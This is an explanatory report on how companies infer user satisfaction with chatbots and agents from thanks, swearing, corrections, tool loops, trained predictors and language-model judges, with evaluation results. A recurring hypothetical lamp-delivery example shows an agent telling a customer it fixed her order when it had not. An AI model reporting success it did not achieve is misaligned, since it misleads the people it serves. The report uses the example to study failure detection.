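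A company can correct for this by contacting a random sample of all users, including those who gave no rating, and following up until most of them answer. If it learns that the response rates are 1% and 4%, it can divide the 8 ratings on each side by those rates to recover the 800 and the 200. It would have to repeat the survey after each redesign, and probably for each kind of task. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) suggest in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* that users are often more explicit about their satisfaction in transactional tasks, such as getting help with accessibility settings, than in open-ended ones, such as brainstorming.

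### Thanks as a habit

People also say thanks because they were brought up to. In the summer of 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and 43% said they regularly write "please" or "thank you" to AI tools (KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*). When pollsters asked polite users in the United States for their reasons, 68% said "it's just my way", the most common answer (Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*).

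Gooding and Grefenstette, of Google DeepMind, give an example of this habit. A participant in their study wanted to chat about what was on television. The assistant recognised the programme but named the wrong episode, and it could not find the right one when the user asked again. The user complained that it was slow, changed the subject, and soon left with the words "Thanks for talking to me." A program that looked for thanks in the last message would have recorded a success, but Gooding and Grefenstette present the conversation as one with mixed satisfaction.

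If a user thanks the assistant every time, their thanks has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information about whether they were satisfied. A missing thanks might be informative. If the user has ended fifty conversations with thanks and ends the next one without it, something may have gone wrong, or they may have been in a hurry. As with reply length, it makes more sense to compare a user's behavior with their own past behavior than with other users'.

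Comparisons between groups are riskier, because some groups are more polite than others. In Talker Research's survey of 2,000 Americans, 52% of millennials said they were polite to AI, against 39% of baby boomers. A company that gained older customers would probably be thanked less often, even if it served them just as well. The same would happen if it expanded into Denmark or Sweden, which were among the least polite countries in YouGov's survey.

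### Swearing at chatbots

Insults seem more reliable than thanks, which may only be polite. In November 2026 Searchable, an analytics company, published a study of how Americans abuse chatbots. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), it covers 8 million messages that users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026 and shared voluntarily. One in three users swore at or insulted a chatbot in that year, and 19.1 of every 10,000 words that users typed or spoke were derogatory, according to the study as quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026).

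*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, a report from Taiwan by 葉 (2026), attributes 52% of the hostile messages to a chatbot that ignored instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. An insult is therefore a good reason to read the conversation, but it would be a poor automatic label for a bad reply, because only about half of the insults were linked to a failed answer and some of the refusals that angered people were presumably correct.

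Searchable also compared complaints that contained swearing with calm ones. By the end of the conversation, the chatbot had resolved 31% of the complaints with swearing and 41% of the calm ones. It never fixed the problem in 35% of the cases with swearing and 24% of the calm ones (24 Канал). These figures do not establish the press reports' conclusion that rudeness makes chatbots perform worse, because people are more likely to swear when a problem is hard or after repeated failed attempts. Calm complaints may also be more specific about what went wrong, which would help the chatbot whatever the tone.

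An experiment can separate tone from difficulty by asking the same questions politely and rudely. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (2025) reports one such test with 250 prompts, in which very rude prompts produced correct answers 84.8% of the time, about four percentage points more than very polite ones. The test used an older model and did not involve users who were angry about an earlier mistake, so it can't settle what happens in real conversations. Still, it makes rudeness alone a less likely explanation for Searchable's gap. If users swear mostly over harder problems, their swearing is evidence of how badly the conversation was already going.

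Estimates of how many people insult chatbots depend heavily on who does the counting and how. A survey by the German industry association Bitkom found that only 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had ever insulted one (heise online's *Men insult AI bots*). A survey by Tidio, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, found that most people had sworn at one at least once. Yet most were also polite to AI even when it frustrated them, and users were often both rude and polite in the same conversation, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. A person who swears at the second reply may be quite happy with the sixth, in which case the insult accurately reflects their disapproval at that moment but not their view of the whole conversation.

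A company can also change how often users swear without changing its model's answers. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. A single angry word after a bad answer hardly fits that description, but some users may now hold back, so insults would become rarer in Claude's logs even if the model failed as often as before. An analyst comparing logs from October and December would have to allow for this.

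### OpenAI's count of good and bad conversations

OpenAI has used this kind of evidence on a very large scale. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used GPT-5 to label interactions as good, bad or unknown, based on whether the user seemed satisfied in the message they sent after a reply. Good interactions became more common over time, and by mid-2025 they were more than four times as frequent as bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

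This looks like the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found, since praise was rare in their logs and negative feedback was common. Better models and different users may explain part of the difference, but the two research teams also counted different things. Liu and colleagues treated a request for missing information as negative feedback, even when the user sounded content. A classifier that looks for signs of satisfaction could label the same message good or unknown. A ratio of good to bad feedback is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ambiguous messages were classified.

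The ratio also leaves out everyone who sent no further message, since there is nothing to classify. The formula for the rating buttons applies here too. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to show their feelings in the next message, a ratio of 4 to 1 means 80% are satisfied. The true figure is 67% (odds of 2 to 1) if satisfied users are twice as likely to show them, and 89% (8 to 1) if dissatisfied users are.

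The upward trend is open to similar doubts, since any of several changes would raise the ratio. ChatGPT may well have given better answers in 2025 than the year before, which is the simplest explanation. But people may also have learned what to ask it for, or its replies may have become warmer, which tends to invite warmer responses whatever the quality of the answer.

Chatterji and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with human ratings of satisfaction and found only marginal agreement. They attributed this to "the inherent difficulty of inferring the user's latent satisfaction from text alone" (quoted in Gooding and Grefenstette). Because the labels are so noisy, averages over many conversations are more reliable than the label on any single one.

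The averages differ widely by subject. Conversations in which people express themselves, such as by talking about their feelings, had the highest ratio, at 7 to 1, while technical help and multimedia, such as making images, had the lowest (eDiscovery Today). ChatGPT may be better at conversation than at fixing computers, but the categories also differ in how soon a user can try the result. Someone who follows bad instructions for fixing a printer finds out within minutes and comes back to complain in the same conversation, so the next message can show whether the instructions worked. When someone wants to talk about a bad day, there is nothing to try, and the next message mostly shows whether they liked the reply when they read it.

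Chatterji and colleagues also compared requests for information or advice ("Asking") with requests to produce something, such as a text or a program ("Doing"). Asking scored higher both with the classifier and in users' direct feedback, according to a passage quoted by National Review. This agreement is reassuring because a flaw in the classifier alone would not affect the direct feedback. But both measures depend on what users can see. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed usually can't tell whether the date is right, and may well say thanks for a wrong one, whereas someone who asks for a poem can tell at once whether it is any good.

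## How the signals are detected

OpenAI had a language model sort ChatGPT conversations into good and bad based on what users wrote. Companies also use two kinds of detector that cost less: fixed rules that match phrases and repetitions, and predictors trained on labelled conversations.

A customer orders a lamp, then asks the agent to have it delivered to her office. The agent changes the default address on her account, which doesn't affect existing orders, and replies, "I've updated your address. Is there anything else?" She writes back, "I meant the address for this order, not my account." The agent now calls the right tool, but the same call fails three times because the warehouse has locked the order. The agent then repeats its earlier reply word for word. After 40 seconds the customer answers, "ok thanks, I'll ring the shop", and leaves.

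A reader can see that this conversation went badly, because the lamp is still on its way to her home and the agent has twice told her otherwise. A detector has to identify the failure from the log, possibly for millions of conversations a day.

### Rules for phrases and repetitions

The Signals framework of Chen and colleagues consists entirely of rules and makes no calls to a language model. It has seven types of signal:

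| Signal | What the rules look for | In the lamp conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Corrections, rephrasing, requests for clarification | "I meant the address for this order" |
| Stagnation | Near-identical replies, unusually long conversations | The repeated reply |
| Disengagement | Requests for a human, announcements of quitting, strong complaints | Nothing |
| Satisfaction | Thanks, "that worked", closing remarks | "ok thanks" |
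| Failure | Tool calls that produce nothing usable | The rejected calls |
| Loop | Repeated calls, or cycles between tools | The same call three times |
| Exhaustion | Outages, usage limits, conversations too long for the model | Nothing |

The program standardises the text of the user's messages and compares it with lists of phrases, allowing for typing errors. Some users rephrase a request without using a phrase such as "I meant", so the program also measures how similar neighbouring messages are. Loops are easier to find because logs record tool calls in a fixed format. Plano, a gateway between applications and language models, implements the framework of Chen and colleagues. It reports a loop after three calls to the same tool, with identical or varied inputs, or after three cycles between tools.

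In the lamp conversation, the rules wrongly count "ok thanks" as satisfaction and probably miss the customer's departure, because few phrase lists would contain "I'll ring the shop". Neither mistake matters for triage, since the correction and the loop are enough to flag the conversation for review.

Chen and colleagues separate exhaustion from the other six types and use it only to diagnose the surrounding system. An event such as an outage at a payment provider does not reflect the agent's decisions, so training on such events could teach the agent spurious lessons.

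There are good reasons not to treat the signals as quality scores. A terse reply may suit an expert but frustrate a beginner, so a fixed rule about terseness would be wrong for one of them. An agent can also chat fluently and pleasantly while making serious errors in its tool calls.

According to its documentation, Plano starts every conversation at a score of 50 out of 100, adds points for satisfaction, and subtracts points for disengagement, tool failures, loops and exhaustion. Misalignment lowers the score only if it affects more than 30% of the user's turns. Plano then sorts the results into five grades, from "excellent" to "severe". In the documentation's example, a conversation in which the user demands a human scores 0 for quality but 1.0, the maximum, for efficiency, because it ended within four turns. The documentation warns that signals do not capture task completion, factual correctness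 or silent abandonment, and that the phrase lists are geared to English, but teams that regularly see "excellent" on a dashboard may well forget these limits.

### Are the flagged conversations worth reading?

Chen and colleagues tested whether their rules find trajectories useful to developers. They took published runs from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests from customers played by a language model. They drew 100 trajectories at random, 100 from those with at least ten user messages, and 100 using the signals. The ten-message filter is what an engineer might try first, since long conversations often go wrong.

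Three experts read all 300 trajectories in shuffled order, without knowing how each had been selected. They called a trajectory informative if it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. Each trajectory's final label was the one most of the experts chose.

| How the trajectories were selected | Informative | Among failed tasks | Among successful tasks |
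|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 28 of 37 (76%) | 26 of 63 (41%) |
| Ten or more user messages | 74% | 59 of 70 (84%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Signals | 82% | 50 of 52 (96%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |

The signals clearly beat random selection (p < 0.001). A reviewer would read an average of 1.22 trajectories for each informative one, instead of 1.85. Of the trajectories selected by the signals, 82% were informative, compared with 74% of those selected by counting messages. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.232), so the test does not establish that the signals are better at finding informative trajectories.

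The better evidence for the signals is in the right-hand columns. The long conversations selected by message count were mostly failures, and failures are usually informative however one finds them. Chen and colleagues recalculated the rates as if every sample had the same mix of failed and successful tasks as the random one. The adjusted rates were 78% for the signals, 63% for message count and 54% for random selection. In successful tasks, the signals found problems such as breaches of company policy and wasteful use of tools, which a filter for failed tasks would miss. But the 63% figure depends heavily on only 30 successful trajectories.

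The three experts agreed only moderately on which trajectories were informative (0.477 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance). The strictest judged 57% of the trajectories informative and the most lenient 74%, a spread twice as wide as the gap between the signals and the message count. When all three found a trajectory informative, they agreed much more on what was wrong with it.

Because the customers were simulated, the test may under-represent satisfaction as much as it does disengagement. Chen and colleagues intended the satisfaction signals to find examples of good work, but only 2 of the 82 informative trajectories were informative because they showed good work. They set out to evaluate the selection as a whole, so they did not measure how often each signal was correct. The results support using the rules to choose which trajectories to read, but they don't show whether a given "misalignment"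 was a real misunderstanding.

### Claude Code's count of swear words

Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding assistant, contains a much simpler set of rules, which became public when Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of the program's code on 31 March 2026. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the program appears to scan prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating", and to log that the user was negative. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine, but Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes a public reply in which Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic uses the signal "to figure out if people are having a good experience" and plots it on a dashboard.

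Some developers found it funny that a language model company would detect anger with regular expressions, a decades-old way to match patterns in text. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leaked code, told Scientific American that the choice was pragmatic. Pattern matching costs practically nothing, whereas sending every prompt to a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. Kim said the count measures whether frustration rises or falls between releases and does not affect the assistant's answers.

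The rule can make many mistakes and still serve that purpose. It would presumably count "wtf, that actually worked" as negative, and it misses polite customers like the one with the lamp. As in an A/B test, the errors must stay equally common, and they may not if a release attracts students who swear more than the earlier professional users.

Rahat Chowdhury, another developer, reported that when an Anthropic employee gets frustrated, the leaked code apparently also makes the program ask for permission to share the transcript (Tangermann). This is a sensible way to use a weak signal, because it only determines when the program asks, and a person then supplies the evidence.

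Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised a different concern, telling Scientific American that a company can collect a signal for one purpose and later use it elsewhere in the product, in ways that users did not expect or agree to. This can happen even when the company detects the signal with a simple pattern match.

### Alexa's three sources of evidence

Rules cover only the signals their designers thought of. A trained predictor learns from examples which combinations of words and behaviour accompany dissatisfaction, but someone has to label those examples.

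*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon combined two kinds of satisfaction label for its voice assistant Alexa. After a small share of requests, Alexa asked users, "Did I answer your question?" and recorded a yes or no. Trained annotators also read and labeled exchanges between users and Alexa. Users know best what they wanted, but Amazon could not ask them often without annoying them, and it made little sense to ask someone who had just interrupted Alexa to make it stop. Annotators can label any exchange but have to guess the user's goal.

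For each exchange, the estimator works through the available evidence in a fixed order:

1. If the user answered yes or no, it accepts the answer.
2. Otherwise, a model trained on users' answers makes a prediction, provided that the request is of a suitable type. The estimator accepts this prediction only if the model is confident.
3. In all remaining cases, a model trained on annotators' labels decides.

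Both models are neural networks of the same design. Their inputs include what the user and Alexa said, the time, the skill (the Alexa app) that handled the request, and whether the device had an active screen. Amazon keeps the full list of features confidential. The network converts each exchange into a list of numbers, then processes the session's exchanges in order, so it can take into account whether the user rephrased a request or interrupted. Park and colleagues removed Alexa's question and the user's answer from the training examples because the model could otherwise have learned to rely on the word "yes", which would be useless in the vast majority of conversations, where Alexa never asks the question.

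They had 1.3 million answers from users, covering 43 types of request, and 500,000 annotated exchanges. These are the results for detecting dissatisfaction when Alexa asks after 0.01% of requests, as it did in the experiment:

| Evidence used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation model alone | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Users' answers and annotation model | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Users' answers and both models | 0.81 | 0.60 |

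Precision is the share of exchanges labelled dissatisfied that really were, and recall is the share of dissatisfied exchanges that the estimator found. Users' answers to Alexa's questions were so rare that they made almost no difference on their own, but they became useful once a model trained on them could make predictions for people whom Alexa had not asked. The full estimator still missed four in ten dissatisfied exchanges.

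The test somewhat favours the full estimator. Park and colleagues treated users' answers as the truth where Alexa could ask for them, and used annotators' labels elsewhere. The model trained on users' answers was therefore tested on the same kind of label it was trained on, whereas the annotation model was tested on both kinds. This choice is reasonable if users judge their own satisfaction better than annotators do, but part of the gain may reflect differences in what users and annotators call dissatisfaction.

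In the lamp conversation, the customer gave no answer that an estimator of this design could use. Suppose the model trained on users' answers puts the chance that she was dissatisfied at 65%, and the company accepts that model's predictions only above 80%. The estimator then uses the annotation model, which puts the chance at 75%, and records the exchange as dissatisfying. The shop cannot learn from this record that the cause was a locked order.

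Park and colleagues also considered evidence specific to each skill but left it for later work. Success might mean 30 seconds of playback for a music service, a route the user does not change within 15 seconds for a navigation app, or a purchase the customer does not cancel within five minutes for a ticket seller. Such rules reflect the outcome more directly than anything in the conversation does, but someone has to write one for every skill.

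### ConvSAT and the meaning of "I am done"

Alexa's estimator can use what users did after a reply, but that information isn't yet available when a system has to fix a conversation in progress. Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein (2019), in *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, built a predictor called ConvSAT for this situation. It estimates satisfaction after every turn, using the current exchange and a few before it.

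ConvSAT was developed using conversations from a chatbot that Emory University had entered in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for systems that chat about films, music and other subjects. It combines the text of the conversation with 51 behavioural features. These include how often the user changes topic, agrees or refuses, how many words neighbouring messages share, how positive the wording is, how long the user pauses before speaking, and how confident the speech recogniser was.

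The researchers argue that text alone is ambiguous. "I am done" probably means that the user has had enough if it follows several failures, but it may just mean that the user has finished if it follows a pleasant talk about three subjects. Removing the behavioural features lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, so most of the information came from the words. In a separate analysis of the behavioural features, the user's longest pause was a strong predictor. A long pause may mean that the user did not understand the reply or did not know how to respond. In the lamp conversation, a 40-second pause could mean that the customer was annoyed or was looking for the shop's phone number.

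Users had rated whole conversations from 1 to 5, but nobody had rated the 81,000 individual turns in the training data, so Choi and colleagues labelled them by rule. They counted four or more turns on one topic, or four agreements in a row, as satisfaction, and four refusals in a row as dissatisfaction. They gave the remaining turns a running average. For the test, two annotators labelled 1,866 turns from 93 conversations by hand.

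| Method | Accuracy per turn | Accuracy for whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules alone | 73.5% | – |
| Best earlier model | 77.4% | 70.9% |
| ConvSAT | 79.3% | 73.1% |

Always guessing the more common label would have been right for about 57% of the turns and 59% of the conversations. ConvSAT did better, so it learned some real signal, but it beat simple rules by only about six points on individual turns. On whole conversations, it classified just two more of the 93 correctly than the earlier model did.

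The per-turn and per-conversation figures also measure different things. Annotators judged the turns from the transcript alone and were instructed to consider how deeply the conversation went into a topic. The training rules also rewarded this depth, so the higher per-turn figure may partly reflect a shared assumption that staying on a topic means being satisfied. For whole conversations, the predictions were compared with the users' own ratings, and the predictor did worse. Conversation length had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.095).

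Choi and colleagues set the threshold between dissatisfied and satisfied ratings at 3.5, after an annotator had read 20 written comments for each rating. All the commenters who gave 1 or 2 were dissatisfied, as were 80% of those who gave 3, 40% of those who gave 4 and 15% of those who gave 5. If the comments were typical, about a quarter of the conversations labelled satisfied came from dissatisfied users, and no predictor could be expected to get all of those labels right. However, fewer than 1% of raters left a comment, and they may have been unusually critical.

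### Judges with written criteria

A language model can already recognize annoyance, so a developer can use one as a judge without collecting a large set of labels. The simplest way is to give it a conversation and ask whether the user was satisfied. But this gives the model no information about what satisfaction looks like among the users of that particular product.

SPUR, which Lin and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, derives this description from conversations that users have rated. Microsoft describes three steps for its Copilot chat assistant on the web:

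1. A language model reads rated conversations and extracts the words in which users showed that they were satisfied or dissatisfied.
2. The model summarises the most common patterns as a short list of written criteria, some for satisfaction (SAT) and some for dissatisfaction (DSAT).
3. For each new conversation, the model checks the criteria and estimates the user's satisfaction from them.

Suppose the shop's list contains two DSAT criteria, "the customer corrects the agent's understanding of the request" and "the customer decides to get help elsewhere", and one SAT criterion, "the customer thanks the agent". The judge gives each criterion up to 10 points. It awards 7 for the correction, 8 for getting help elsewhere and only 2 for the thanks, since the customer is plainly giving up. The total is 2 − (7 + 8) = −13, which counts as dissatisfied. These numbers are invented. Unlike phrase rules,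 a judge can recognise that "I'll ring the shop" means the customer is leaving, and discount the thanks that come with it. A manager can also see which criteria produced the result and remove one that makes no sense.

SPUR labels every conversation as satisfied (SAT) or dissatisfied (DSAT), although many users are neither. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) compared SPUR with its own method on three dialogue datasets that included neutral labels, and had to treat scores close to zero as neutral. Where a company sets the limits of this neutral range affects the share of satisfied users it reports from the same conversations.

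WildFeedback, a later project that turns chat logs into training data, reused SPUR's criteria. This saves effort, but the criteria may not fit users other than those they were derived from. For example, people who use Copilot to search the web may express dissatisfaction differently from people who use a chatbot to write fiction. Individuals also differ. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of a SPUR-style judge correlated with users' own ratings of single turns at only 0.13. The correlation was 0.36 for a judge that also had a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations.

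*BoRP* (2026) combines judges with trained predictors. A language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring conversations and writes a 1-to-5 scoring guide. A regression then estimates a conversation's score from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text.

### TRACE and the threshold of 0.7

A judge's opinion becomes useful to a company when it leads to a decision, such as whether to investigate a conversation. TRACE, the Amazon system for repairing faulty agents published in August 2026, makes that decision with a formula. A language model reads the conversation and looks for eight kinds of dissatisfaction. For every signal it finds, it quotes the evidence and states its confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then computes

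c = max(weight × confidence)

over all the signals found, and passes the conversation on if c is at least 0.7. In the version that accompanies the prompt, Zhao and colleagues set these weights:

| Signal | Weight | Confidence needed to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Repair, request for clarification, repetition | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Negative sentiment, drift, abandonment | 0.5 | Impossible |

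A technical failure of a tool has weight 1.0 and always passes the conversation on. A repeated request has weight 0.8, so one that the model reports with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and just passes. A signal of weight 0.5 can never pass alone, because its maximum score is 0.5. Swearing, which Anthropic plots on its own chart, would not be enough for TRACE to open an investigation.

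Taking the maximum also means weak signals do not add up. A user who is angry, changes the subject and then writes "forget it" scores at most 0.5. If each of these three signals independently had a 50% chance of indicating a real failure, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Taking the maximum avoids counting one problem three times, but it also means TRACE gives no extra weight to multiple signals when they come from separate problems.

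Whether a message passes can depend on which of two similar labels the model chooses. When the lamp customer writes "I meant the address for this order, not my account", the model might label it a correction or a repair, because TRACE's definitions of both include example phrases with "I meant". With a confidence of 0.8, a correction scores 0.80 and passes, while a repair scores 0.64 and does not. TRACE would flag this conversation anyway because of the failed tool calls.

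Zhao and colleagues classify abandonment as an explicit signal but give it a weight of 0.5, which conflicts with their rule that explicit signals have weight 1.0 and always pass. Anyone who rebuilds the system has to choose between investigating every abandoned session and investigating none because of abandonment alone.

To test the detector, Zhao and colleagues generated 60 conversations with a dissatisfied user and 15 without. It classified all 75 correctly, as did a language model given only the instruction "Is the user dissatisfied? Output true/false." The researchers conclude that current models recognise dissatisfaction well without a list of signals. The synthetic conversations may also have been too easy, because each dissatisfied user left clear signs in the text. Real users often leave none, so a perfect score on this test is weak evidence of performance in a live product.

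The list adds a starting point for repairs. TRACE uses the user's correction to work out what the user expected (here, a new address for the order) and what the agent delivered (a new address for the account). A language model then traces the trajectory backwards to find the earliest step that introduced the discrepancy. It identified the exact step in 72.7% of the test conversations. Another agent treats this diagnosis as a hypothesis, reads the instructions and documents that the faulty agent used, and proposes a change for a person to approve. It proposed the right kind of change to the right file in 82% of the conversations. This rate is higher than 72.7% because this agent sometimes found the true cause even when the diagnosis was wrong.

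A customer may ask about a delivery, a refund and a gift card in one long conversation. TRACE can first divide the conversation where the subject changes, so that a complaint about the refund does not count against the answer about the delivery.

### Cost, coverage and blind spots

| | Phrase rules | Trained predictors | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Lists of phrases and thresholds | Thousands to millions of labels | A prompt, and rated conversations if it is to learn criteria |
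| Cost per conversation | Close to nothing | Low | At least one call to a language model |
| Coverage | Every conversation, but only listed phrases and patterns, often in one language | Every conversation similar to the training data | Any wording, but often only a sample of conversations because of the cost |
| Typical false alarm | "wtf, that's brilliant" | A long pause while the user answers the door | A routine follow-up question read as a complaint |
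| Typical miss | "I'll ring the shop" | Problems in a feature added after training | Dissatisfaction that only someone who knows the user would notice |
| Reason for the result | The matching phrase | Usually none | A written explanation, which may not be the real reason |

Rules take some computing power. Plano's documentation describes its own analysis as "CPU-heavy" and offers a way to switch it off. But a judge costs much more to run. Suppose a company has a million conversations a day, each 3,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and its judge costs one dollar per million tokens. Judging every conversation costs 3,000 dollars a day. If rules select a tenth of the conversations for the judge, judging costs 300 dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods in this way in future work.

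The saving reduces coverage, because the judge evaluates only the conversations that the rules select. If the rules catch 60% of the failures and the judge recognises 90% of those, the company finds 54%. A better judge could raise this to at most 60%. To learn what the rules miss, the company would also need to send the judge a random sample of the unselected conversations.

Some failures would go undetected even if a company judged every conversation. Suppose the lamp customer had believed the agent's first reply, answered "Great, thanks!" and left. The rules would record satisfaction. A predictor's input would be a short conversation with a cheerful ending, and a judge using criteria like SPUR's would find only thanks. The tool call would have succeeded too, since the agent did change an address. The shop would have to compare the customer's request with the order in its database to catch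 the mistake before the lamp went to the wrong address.

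## How well the signals match users' own ratings and good answers

If the lamp customer had thanked the agent and left, annotators and a detector would have classified her as satisfied, and she would have said the same, even though the lamp was going to the wrong address.

Researchers have to ask four separate questions: whether annotators agree with each other, whether a detector agrees with the annotators, whether the detector's labels match the user's own view, and whether that view reflects the quality of the answer. A company that calls its detector "92% accurate" may have measured only its agreement with annotators.

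### What annotators can read from a transcript

Developers train or test most detectors on annotators' labels, so disagreement among annotators limits how well those detectors can be trained or tested. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had four experts mark satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 50 WildChat conversations containing more than 500 messages. At least two experts read each conversation. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for satisfaction and 0.54 for dissatisfaction.

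PARADISE measured task success with kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. The correction matters because most messages contain neither praise nor complaint. If two annotators each marked a random 15% of messages as satisfied, they would agree on 74.5% of the messages (0.15² + 0.85²). Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In this example, a kappa of 0.70 would mean that the annotators agreed on about 92% of the messages.

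Dissatisfaction is probably harder to label because much of it is mild. Half of the experts' dissatisfaction labels were for requests to revise a reply, and a request like "make it shorter" may be a complaint or just the next step. Liu and colleagues' annotators had similar trouble separating the kinds of negative feedback.

Agreement can be much lower when annotators have to imagine what a user would prefer. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators compared 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed 47% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn. Their average kappa was 0.33, and they were unanimous on about a quarter of the items.

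When two annotators label the same conversation differently, a detector can't match both. But high agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are right, because they all read the same transcript and don't know what happened afterwards.

### Detectors against annotators

The experts in Shi and colleagues' study discussed their disagreements and settled on one label for each message. The researchers then tested GPT-4o, the model they had used to find feedback throughout WildChat. The published rates imply the following results for 1,000 messages like those in the test:

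| | Satisfaction | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that express it | 156 | 297 |
| Found by the model | 115 | 144 |
| Missed | 41 | 153 |
| False alarms | 42 | 29 |
| Precision | 73.2% | 83.3% |
| Recall | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 84.4% | 70.3% |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the model labels correctly, including the many that express neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction. A program that never reported satisfaction would be useless but still right 84% of the time. Precision and recall give no credit for correctly ignoring ordinary messages. By these measures, about a quarter of the model's satisfaction labels were wrong, and it missed more than half of the messages that expressed dissatisfaction.

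The rarer an event is, the more accuracy can overstate how well a detector works. Across WildChat, GPT-4o found satisfaction in 1.3% of utterances and dissatisfaction in 4.4%. If those rates were correct, a program that never reported satisfaction would be almost 99% accurate. The rates also suggest that the 50 test conversations contained unusually many signals, so the test may not show how precise the labels are across the whole collection. Precision tends to fall as an event becomes rarer, because there are more ordinary messages that could be mislabeled as signals.

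The setup of a test can matter as much as the model. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in two ways. In the easier test, it read three-message excerpts in which the last message always contained feedback. It found 69% of the feedback (its recall), and its precision was 100% because false alarms were impossible. In the harder test, it labeled every user message after the first in whole conversations, and its recall fell to 36% and its precision to 61%.

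Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. The researchers found feedback in 83% of the later messages in those conversations, so a program that flagged every later message would have had higher precision and perfect recall. This comparison is rough because the published counts and rates are not quite consistent. An earlier prompt for the same task had a precision of 76% and a recall of 27%, so rewording the prompt was enough to trade one kind of error for another.

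Both models date from 2024, and current ones should do better. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* used Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini as judges. Their average kappa with individual annotators was 0.34, well above the 0.19 between annotators. This can happen if a judge is closer to the prevailing opinion than a typical annotator is.

Judges also do best on cases people find clear. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a judge giving yes-or-no labels matched the most common human label 93% of the time when all five annotators agreed. When only two of the five had chosen that label, the judge matched it 76% of the time. Testing a detector only on clear cases will therefore overstate how well it does on the rest.

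### Asking the person who was there

Annotators can only guess what a user wanted, so Wang and colleagues collected ratings from the users themselves. They paid 115 people in China to plan meals, gifts, trips or ways of learning a skill with an assistant. After each conversation, the participants rated every reply from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested automatic judges on 6,474 replies to 90 of the participants.

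The SPUR-style judge's scores correlated very weakly with the users' ratings, at 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring the correlation shows that the judge's scores can explain less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation is low partly because this judge answered only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", which the researchers converted to scores of 4 and 3. But judges that used the whole scale, without background information about the user, reached only 0.16 to 0.21.

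Detecting dissatisfaction was also difficult. Participants gave 84% of the replies in the full collection a 4 or 5, and the researchers counted lower ratings as dissatisfaction. The SPUR-style judge had an F1 score of 0.30 for detecting dissatisfaction, compared with about 0.27 for labeling every reply dissatisfying.

Wang and colleagues' own judge did better because it read a summary of each user's ratings before scoring a new reply. A language model writes this summary from the user's ratings in other kinds of task, so when the judge scores travel plans, it has not seen how the user rated travel plans. The summary, which the researchers call a memory, records the user's average score, what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5, and preferences such as short answers.

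A calibration step then adjusts the scores for how generously or strictly the user rates. It ranks the judge's scores for one user in one kind of task and replaces them with scores in the same proportions as the user's earlier ratings. If a user gave a 5 to 60% of earlier replies, the top 60% of the new ones get a 5.

The researchers tested the steps separately on 1,594 replies to 20 of the users:

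| Judge | Correlation with users | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.139 | 0.046 |
| The same with memory | 0.300 | 0.351 |
| The same with memory and calibration | 0.338 | 0.405 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with both | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with both | 0.421 | 0.416 |

Memory made the largest difference. Newer models added less, and hardly improved the detection of dissatisfied users at all.

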